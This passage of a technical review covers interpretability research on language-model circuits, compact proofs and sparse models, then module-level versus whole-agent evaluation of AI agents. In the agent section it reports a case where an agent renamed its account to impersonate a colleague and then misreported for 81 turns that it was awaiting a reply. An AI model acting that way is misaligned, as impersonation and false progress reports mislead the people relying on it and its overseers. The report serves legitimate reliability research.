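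Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the task of picking the right name. Their program searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections zeroed, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appeared in at least one of the circuits. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and could find other good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

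Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which respond when other heads fail. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that several circuits can do the task, because a search through about 32,500 connections may assemble a route that works in isolation but that the intact model does not rely on. When they removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. Either the few shared connections are vital, or the connections outside both circuits interfere. In both cases, a circuit's success in isolation does not show that it would work within the rest of the network.

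Circuits that look different may also share one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some other words, and then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, changing only how common the words in the task were.

In the largest model, circuits for copying words of different frequency shared about 37% of their connections, while two circuits extracted for words of the same frequency shared only about 39%. Most of the difference therefore came from the extraction process, not from the model copying rare and common words differently. Connections found only in the circuit for one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by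 the circuits for most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

These tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The circuits for these two rules differed in both structure and function. They did not look for differences at particular word positions or inside components, so the models might still treat rare words differently at those levels.

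The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits with little overlap, while Bayat Makou and colleagues did not, and the circuits they found shared a core. Both studies found that a search returns one of several adequate circuits, so it is a mistake to call the result "the" circuit for a task or to infer two mechanisms from two different lists of connections.

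### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

If a model needs a circuit for one task, it may need that circuit for every other task too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter from one example of a task to the next. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

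The researchers studied five models on six tasks, including addition, picking the right name and answering school science questions. They identified each task's circuit in two ways, once using attention heads and whole layers of neurons as the parts, and once using single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated importance. The circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

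| | Heads and layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are thus consistent but not specific, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. A second method for estimating importance gave the same contrast, with 78.4% and 4.5% in the first row and 5.4 and 26.8 points in the second row.

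The circuits of heads and layers were not specific to their tasks because they shared many parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of which were whole layers of neurons. If addition failed after a researcher removed the "addition circuit", that would show that addition needs those parts, but not that they are devoted to addition. Superposition may contribute to this overlap, since one layer can represent different concepts that different tasks use.

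There were exceptions. Components in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with were fairly specific to addition. Removing them lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for picking the right name did not lower accuracy on that task.

The choice of method also affected which heads and layers were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. On average, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

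Given these results, a developer who tried to disable an unwanted behaviour by removing its circuit of heads and layers would probably damage other abilities. Removing its neuron circuit would damage them less, but that circuit would leave out most of the neurons that matter in any particular example.

### Moving a head's state into another prompt

If an attention head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used this test on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with three weaker kinds of evidence:

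1. Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
3. Repair: after the head is removed, restoring its activation in the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: copying its activation into another prompt brings the computation along.

Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads for adding and subtracting clock times did well on the first three tests. Removing five of them cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5. A classifier could extract information about the task from their activations. Restoring the activation of the most important of the five while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing it.

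Quirke then copied this head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This made the answer to the addition prompt about 3.4 times as probable. The corresponding increase was about 3.8 times in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, so the activation had carried over something about the source prompt in general rather than addition in particular.

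None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests, but the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and type of task. A negative result is also informative only if the method would have detected a real transfer, so Quirke checked the method with a set of activations already known to carry a task. Adding these activations raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, overriding an explicit instruction worked in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. The experiments show that the first three kinds of evidence do not establish the fourth, but they do not rule out that some heads carry an instruction that could work in another prompt.

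### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when the signals from the rest of the model are replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same search method. On one set of prompts, they calculated a standard faithfulness score from the probabilities each circuit gave to possible answers. On a separate set, they counted how often each circuit gave an acceptable answer, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the intact model.

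When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The gap in these cases was small, an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. The researchers used only 100 new prompts per task, so a one-point difference is a single prompt, and some of these reversals could be due to chance.

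The problem was much worse when they calculated the score with signals set to zero. In a separate experiment, they made altered versions of a published circuit for giving an end year later than the start year. With signals set to zero, the worse circuit got the better score in 53% of pairs, and it was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

Replacing signals outside a circuit can distort the circuit's score, because the parts inside receive the replacements and may behave differently than they do in the intact model. Suppose a neuron in the circuit adds two inputs, a and b, subtracts 5, and outputs the result or 0, whichever is larger. Input a comes from inside the circuit and is 1 or 0 depending on the right answer. Input b comes from outside and is always 5 in the intact model, so the neuron's output equals a. If a researcher sets b to 0, the neuron always outputs 0 and the circuit looks useless.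 Another circuit that passes on a weak copy of a without needing b would then score higher, even if it contributes little in the intact model. Taking b from another prompt would solve the problem here, but not if b varied between prompts.

To check this explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. This corrected the ranking on both sets in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, typically the missing inputs to a single component. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so a few may have succeeded by luck, but the result is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings.

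A circuit's score can also be too high because the test includes connections outside the circuit. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if their search selected any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Certifying that a circuit is stable

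Adding or removing a few examples can change which circuit a search finds. To address this, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples. If more than a share τ of the runs include a component, the method certifies that it belongs to the circuit. If more than a share τ leave it out, the method certifies that it does not belong. Otherwise the method certifies neither result and leaves the component out of the circuit.

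Suppose each run drops every example with probability 0.9, and τ is 0.95. If someone changes five examples, the probability that a run drops all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The change makes no difference to those runs, so it can affect at most 41% of the votes. A component with more than 95% of the votes would still have at least 54%, a majority. Six changes could affect 47% of the votes and might reduce the component's share to 48%. In general, the guarantee covers

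r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes, where p is the probability of dropping an example and the brackets mean rounding down. With these numbers r is 5. Because the researchers can do only a limited number of runs, they estimate the votes and state the guarantee with a chosen level of confidence.

The certified circuits were up to 80% smaller and up to 56% more accurate than those from the same search without voting. In an image classifier's circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept a neuron that responded to teeth and left out one that responded to birds, presumably because only some of the photographs showed birds.

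The guarantee covers a few changes to one dataset, but neuron 221 in BERT seemed to change its meaning when researchers switched to another. A stable part may also carry no information about the question. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, the same neuron had the strongest effect for all ten questions, so a vote among searches that zero neurons would probably have kept it.

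## Attempts to rebuild or certify a model from its explained parts

Anyone who understands every part of a model, and how the parts connect, should be able to rebuild the model's behaviour from the explanations or prove limits on it. This is the strictest test of an explanation, because anything the explanation leaves out shows up as a difference from the model. The rebuilt version should also make the model's mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits in GPT-2 small for picking the right name. The circuits' answers matched the full model's on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit that matches the model only when the model is right may be doing the task in a different way.

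### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets its contract. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved guarantees about much smaller networks, using an explanation of how those networks work. They trained 151 transformers from different random starts to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

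The output of such a model is the result of three paths:

1. The attention path sets how strongly the head attends to each of the four numbers.
2. The copying path turns what the head attends to into a vote for an answer.
3. The direct path carries the last number straight to the output.

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and raises the model's output score for the numbers it attends to. The direct path has little effect on the output.

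Running a model on every input always proves its accuracy, which here means checking 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, sequences. This requires no understanding of the model and is impractical for a larger one. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to skip most of the checks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy and a simpler one should require less computation.

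Attention takes a weighted average, so a model that handles simple mixtures of numbers correctly also handles more complicated ones. To cover the sequence 12, 50, 30, 7, it is enough to check the sequences that contain 50, end in 7, and use only 7, 50 and one of 12 or 30. Proofs that need less computation also use the finding that attention rises with the size of the number. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for that group.

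| Method of proof | Proven accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 0.9992 | 140 trillion |
| Separate the three paths and check simple mixtures | 0.953 | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of attention to group numbers | 0.702 | 2 million |
| Also reduce the attention path to its main pattern | 0.675 | 4 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error this causes | 0.284 | 4 million |

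The models' actual accuracy is the same in every row, and only the guaranteed accuracy falls. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the worst one they list guarantees an accuracy of only 0.000003. On models this small, the last two simplifications also don't save computation.

Some of the loss comes from checking the paths separately. Suppose two paths add 5 and −3 to the right answer's lead on one input, and 1 and 4 on another. The leads are 2 and 5, so the model is right both times. But someone who knows only each path's lowest contribution must allow for a lead of 1 − 3 = −2 and so can't certify either answer, although this combination never occurs. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by using a single calculation for the portions of two paths that depend on the same number. Without that step, the 0.702 in the table would have been 0.349.

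A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or just that the proof is wasteful. Some evidence suggests that the quality of the explanation matters. Among proofs of the same length that approximate attention by its main pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for models in which that pattern was more dominant. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to small networks that learn an algebraic operation. The proofs gave guarantees for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed turned out not to fit the explanation. The study also found that two earlier explanations of such networks, which had been presented as an understanding of the internals, left out much of the structure.

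### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Explaining a part usually leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. If nobody knows how the remainders of different parts combine, a proof has to allow for the worst combination.

Suppose a model adds up the outputs of 100 parts, and the explanation of each part is off by 0.01. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is off by 1.0. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically off by about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. A proof that can't rule out the first case must allow for an error of 1.0, about ten times the typical error in the second.

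This happened even in the one-head models. The attention path is a product of four matrices, and its main pattern describes the product well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

Errors can grow faster when they pass through many layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for this:

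ε<sub>l</sub> ≤ K<sub>l</sub> ε<sub>l−1</sub> + t<sub>l</sub>

Here ε<sub>l</sub> is the error after layer l, K<sub>l</sub> is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and t<sub>l</sub> is the new error that the layer's explanation adds. If every K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the upper limit on the error after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error of a single layer. The real error may be tiny, but showing this requires explaining why the layers don't magnify it.

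Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. These estimates would be much tighter, but they would not be guarantees. They could also be badly wrong if the errors share a cause, as the failures of two copies of the same language model often do.

### Replacing neurons with features

Because of superposition, many researchers now break models into parts other than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. A transcoder uses similar features to approximate the computation in a layer of neurons, and a crosscoder uses one list of features for several layers.

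The features of a sparse autoencoder are parts of a stand-in for the model, so someone must check that the stand-in matches the model. When OpenAI researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to turn a crosscoder into a compact proof, which avoids writing a new proof by hand for each model. The proof gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of neurons, but not for a whole model. One reason is that several features can feed the same neuron. Suppose one feature contributes 2 to a neuron, another contributes −3, and the neuron outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. The neuron outputs 2 for the first feature alone and 0 for the second alone, but for both together it outputs 0 rather than their sum, 2.

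The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories, the largest feature's average share of what the features contribute to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy. With a somewhat stronger penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron of the middle layer retained 63% of what the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty makes the parts easier to combine, but the features still miss a lot, recovering over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's predictions but only 13% of the last layer's.

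Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify an upper limit on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it replaces when words are swapped for synonyms. In GPT-2, both this limit and the largest differences found by a search were higher for later layers, so the growing gap is not just a weakness of the proof method. Retraining the stand-in for one layer lowered its certified limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would stay among the strongest after such swaps. Part of this instability comes from the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

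These certificates do not yet combine into a certificate for the whole model. Each holds only for a range of inputs to its layer, and Ladner and Althoff estimated that range from examples. In contract terms, each layer's guarantee rests on the assumption that its inputs stay within the range. Nobody has proved that the outputs of earlier layers always do, because the method can't yet handle a full model.

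### Training a model to have simple parts

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the parts simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when everything outside it was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Disabling a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance on the task.

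The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the model must produce the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues used their explanation of another circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. The model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score on the original examples, because the researchers predicted the whole model's behaviour from the explained parts.

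Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their explanations cover separate tasks rather than everything a model does.

To avoid replacing existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed a sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

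Gao and colleagues also admit that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It has two conditions:

1. If the explanation treats two activations of a part as having the same meaning, swapping them must not harm performance. For example, the signal for a double quotation mark must still work when it comes from a different program that also uses one.
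2. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other text must not harm performance.

The sparse models met the first condition on some tasks but not others. The second condition is harder to meet than the test with average activations. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 0.5, and a supposedly irrelevant part adds either 1 or −1 to that lead. Fixing that part at its average of 0 leaves the lead at 0.5, but using its activations from other texts lowers the lead to −0.5 about half the time. Gao and colleagues argue that averages are unlikely to make a circuit look much better than it is, but they agree that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

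### Dividing the weights of an existing model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a 2026 Goodfire report, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues divided an ordinary model's weights into new parts. Each part detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. The parts can span several attention heads, and together with a small remainder they add up exactly to the original weights.

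The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The method divided it into about 10,000 active parts and identified about 205 of them as necessary at any one position in a text. The table shows the model's loss when it predicted text with different sets of parts, where a lower loss means better predictions. The last column shows how far into training the original model had the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of original training |
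|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Only parts judged at all necessary | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts judged clearly necessary | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts therefore contain nearly everything the model does, but the short list of necessary parts for each position leaves out a good deal. The 8% to 12% is similar to the 10% for GPT-4, although Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the weights of all four layers, not just one. The comparison is only rough because the two models differ so much in size.

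A set of parts can reproduce every known output of a model perfectly and still explain nothing about the model. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example, in which someone invents a separate part for every text, designed to produce the right output for that text, and calls all the others unnecessary. They therefore require that it make no difference whether someone removes the unnecessary parts, keeps them or keeps half of each, in any combination.

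This requirement matters when combining explanations. Suppose parts A and B explain one sentence and parts C and D explain another. An explanation of both sentences needs all four parts, so C and D are present when the model processes the first sentence. If their presence changes the prediction, the combined explanation fails even though each explanation works alone.

A few parts of a model can produce a prediction on their own but fail to produce it when other parts are restored. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and six of its parts alone give 0.895. When a program searched for the most harmful way to restore the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six parts promote "her" but do not suppress the alternatives. A set of 150 parts, chosen to withstand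 such a search, kept the probability at 0.443.

The division as a whole withstands only a weak search. The difference between the original predictions and those after a search, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers say it is unclear whether this is robust enough to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the model. Perfect robustness may be an unrealistic standard, because a strong search can exploit random interference between parts that really are unused.

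### A definition of a compositional explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a formal definition of the goal of these projects. One can explain a model by explaining each part and joining the explanations along the connections between parts, or by observing what the parts and the whole do. The interpretation is compositional if both methods give the same explanation.

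Suppose one part doubles a number and passes it to another part that adds 3. Combining the two explanations gives "double it and add 3", which must match what the whole does. "Makes positive numbers larger" is also true of the first part but is too vague to predict the result. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct its part to within a chosen error. They prefer the shortest explanation that meets this requirement.

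The paper argues that such explanations necessarily recover the behaviour of the whole. This is true if every reconstruction is exact. If each part is slightly off, the errors can compound, as in the ten-layer example, so limiting the error of each part does not by itself usefully limit the error of the whole. The paper is theoretical and does not test the definition on a trained model.

The definition clarifies one way that explaining a model through its parts can fail. If the model's original parts mix two jobs, such as recognising an animal and recognising its colour, even a perfect description of each part may not give a usable explanation of the model. Someone would first have to divide the model differently, separating the jobs without changing what the model does.

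### Wrong parts, or no simple parts

Optimists think that earlier attempts failed because researchers chose the wrong parts. Bushnaq and colleagues note that neurons, heads and layers do not always correspond to separate computations, and found behaviours spread over several heads. The sparse models also support this view, since circuits for the same tasks were 16 times smaller in a model with simpler connections. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and simplicity.

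Gauderis and colleagues add the mathematical argument that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be divided into a manageable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. However, a network's own additions and multiplications are already such a division, and nobody can understand a language model by reading billions of them. The optimists' argument also requires the small functions to correspond to ideas that people can grasp, which Gauderis and colleagues state as a conjecture.

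Some researchers doubt that such a division always exists. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to compound. Even Gao and colleagues, who build sparse models, accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In the broad survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

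The experiments so far can't settle this. Success on 20 small programming tasks is weak evidence of how a model plans a long project, and a failed search for simple parts doesn't prove that there are none. The sceptics' case would be stronger if the unexplained share kept growing with the size of the model even as methods improved. No one can yet tell whether it does, because the methods differ too much in what they measure.

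Gao and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of explaining an ordinary model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. This would take less work than explaining everything. But a guarantee that the model does not deceive would still require a bound on what the unexplained parts can do, and in the compact proofs, the allowance for such parts was mostly what weakened the guarantee.

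## Tests of an agent's modules against tests of the complete agent

An agent's scaffold is easier to take apart than a neural network, and developers can test each of its modules alone, on inputs they have prepared:

| Module | What it does | A typical test of it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes text and requests for tools | Questions with known answers |
| Planner | Splits a task into steps | Graders judge whether the plan is complete |
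| Retriever | Finds relevant documents | The share of relevant documents it finds |
| Memory | Stores information and returns it later | Questions about earlier sessions |
| Tools | Search, calculate or change files | Ordinary software tests |
| Checker | Accepts or rejects finished work | A mixture of correct and faulty work |

To predict how well the complete agent will work, developers then need a rule for combining the results.

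### Ten steps at 95% each

The simplest rule is to multiply. If a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the agent gets all ten right with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Probability of completing the task |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 60% |
| A shared cause, such as an ambiguous request, makes all ten steps fail in the same 5% of runs | 95% |
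| No two steps ever fail in the same run | 50% |
| Failures are independent, but the agent notices half of its errors and retries those steps once | 77% |
| Failures are independent, but every step after the first works only 90% of the time on the inputs that earlier steps produce | 37% |

The last case can arise even if every module passed its own test. For example, developers may have tested the retriever with clear search queries, but the planner writes vague ones.

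*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the multiplication rule with measured results by giving 19 models simulated office jobs, such as repairing a nightly data request that fails because a password has expired. The models passed 93% of single subtasks. They passed 74% of chains of 20 subtasks when chains that no model passed were excluded, and 61% when they were included. The success rate on long chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the rates for the separate subtasks.

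Agents didn't necessarily recover from that many errors. The grade for a chain depends only on the last subtask and the earlier ones it needs, so an agent can pass without completing all 20. An agent also has to deliver an answer for each subtask tested alone, but only one for a whole chain, so multiplying 20 success rates counts the risk of a badly delivered answer 20 times. That risk is large, since in 77% of the failed runs the agent did the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

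The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence of recovery, from 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On two scientific computing benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent completed the task. Agents that corrected an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Part of this difference may arise because easy tasks make both correction and success more likely.

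Errors that agents don't correct can spread. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In 95 failed runs of teams of agents, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents recover, because runs in which they recovered would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The figures also depend on classifications made by a language model.

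Researchers disagree about how success on individual steps relates to success on whole tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) argues that skill at separate steps does not reliably combine into success on the whole task, and that success falls faster with task length than a constant error rate would predict. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law, and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. A large drop in success from steps to tasks isn't enough to settle this, because independent errors would also produce one. If failures were independent, an agent that meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time would meet all ten only 35% of the time.

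### Replacing one module at a time

Researchers can also swap modules and measure the complete agent. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who's the MVP?* with a benchmark called CapaBench. Their agent has four modules: planning, reasoning about the next step, action (which writes the command or tool request) and reflection on mistakes. They ran all four on a small model, Llama 3 8B, then substituted another model in every possible combination of modules, which makes 16 versions of the agent. They tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks.

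The table shows some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems.

| Modules that use Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Planning | 18.4% |
| Planning and reflection | 21.2% |
| Planning and action | 63.2% |
| Planning, reasoning and action | 78.0% |
| All four | 84.4% |

Upgrading only the planner lowered the score slightly, although the paper describes this as an improvement. The drop of eight problems could be chance, but the upgrade clearly didn't help much when the weak model still had to carry out the plan.

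A larger model can make the agent worse. When Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B in all four modules, the agent's success rate at choosing flights for two travellers fell from 19.9% to 1.6%.

Tests of single modules were still somewhat informative. Yang and colleagues cut successful algebra runs into 2,180 single steps, gave the steps to each model, and had another model grade the responses. Across models, these grades correlated with each module's average contribution to the complete agent at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. However, the steps came from successful runs, so the models received good inputs, which a module in a poorly performing agent often would not receive.

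### Sharing the credit

The "average contribution" here is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Suppose upgrading an agent's planner adds 2 points to its score, upgrading its retriever adds 3, and upgrading both adds 15. The extra 10 points come from the interaction. To divide the 15 points, one considers both orders in which a developer could make the upgrades:

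| Order | Credit to planner | Credit to retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Planner first | 2 | 13 |
| Retriever first | 12 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 8 |

The Shapley values are 7 points for the planner upgrade and 8 for the other, although neither adds that much alone. A developer who upgraded only the planner, expecting 7 points, would gain 2.

With n modules, the Shapley value of module i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

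where S runs over every set of upgraded modules that leaves out i, |S| is the number of modules in S, and v is the agent's score. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i.

Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which makes them convenient for dividing credit, but that doesn't mean they predict how an agent will perform. On algebra, Claude's planning module had a Shapley value of 2.1 points, yet installing it alone lowered the score by 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues also built mixed agents by choosing the model with the highest Shapley value for each module. On online shopping, the mixed agent scored 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best agent that used one model throughout. On mathematics, however, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% scored by an agent that used Qwen2.5-32B in all four modules. The mixed agent's models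 may have worked together poorly, an explanation the researchers suggest for geometry.

The values also depend on what a module replaces. When Yang and colleagues switched the starting model from Llama 3 8B to GPT-3.5 on robot tasks, 92% of pairs of models kept their order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that removing modules, instead of replacing them, produces scores that mean little, because most subsets of a tightly connected agent can't run at all. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to teams of agents. Removal gave most of the importance to a few essential agents, such as the coordinator, while swapping in a different model spread it more evenly across coordinated teams. Asking a language model to guess the effect of a removal took less computation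 but was unreliable. On one planning benchmark, its guesses disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because it predicted success and the team failed. In a medical team, some agents that improved diagnoses lowered the team's score for ethics, so a module's value for one property may be a poor guide to its value for another.

### Components that help only in some combinations

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: tools, plus instructions for planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions that required combining facts from several articles, with scores from 0 to 1. Over ten repetitions, the agent averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On school mathematics, the best combination was tools, reasoning and reflection, which solved 43% of problems, compared with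 22% for tools alone and 24% for all five.

Adding up the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scores on the question-answering task. Liu concludes that developers can assess each component independently, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 92% suggests. The published scores imply that the presence of tools accounts for about 86% of the variation by itself, partly because agents without tools also lacked the standard way to submit an answer. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the rest. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score by 0.07, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised it by 0.09. Both figures come from a single repetition, so some of the reversal may be noise.

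Extra components may stop lowering the agent's score when the model is stronger. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all its components. But a component can still do harm with a strong model, as in *MADE* (2026), where an agent built on GPT-5.1 to search for new materials did better after the researchers removed a tool that scored candidates. Other components are hard to do without. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing an agent's memory module with a long text input cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%.

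### One model in several scaffolds

A scaffold can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives these figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for a scaffold designed for coding and a general one:

| Model | Coding scaffold | General scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46% | 12% |

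Both models lose 34 points, so there is no interaction here, and any one of the four numbers can be calculated from the other three by adding and subtracting. On a web-browsing benchmark, however, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI models in another. Nobody could have identified the best pair there by ranking the models in one scaffold and the scaffolds with one model.

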